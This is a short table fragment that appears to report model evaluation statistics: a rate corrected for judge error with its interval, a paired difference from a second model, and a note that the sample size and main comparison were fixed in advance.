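| Rate corrected for judge error | 1.1%, with a population interval of 0% to 3.1% |
| Difference from model B | 1.0 point (0.06 to 1.94), paired by prompt, correlation 0.84 |
| Plan | Sample size and main comparison fixed in advance; number of other comparisons listed |
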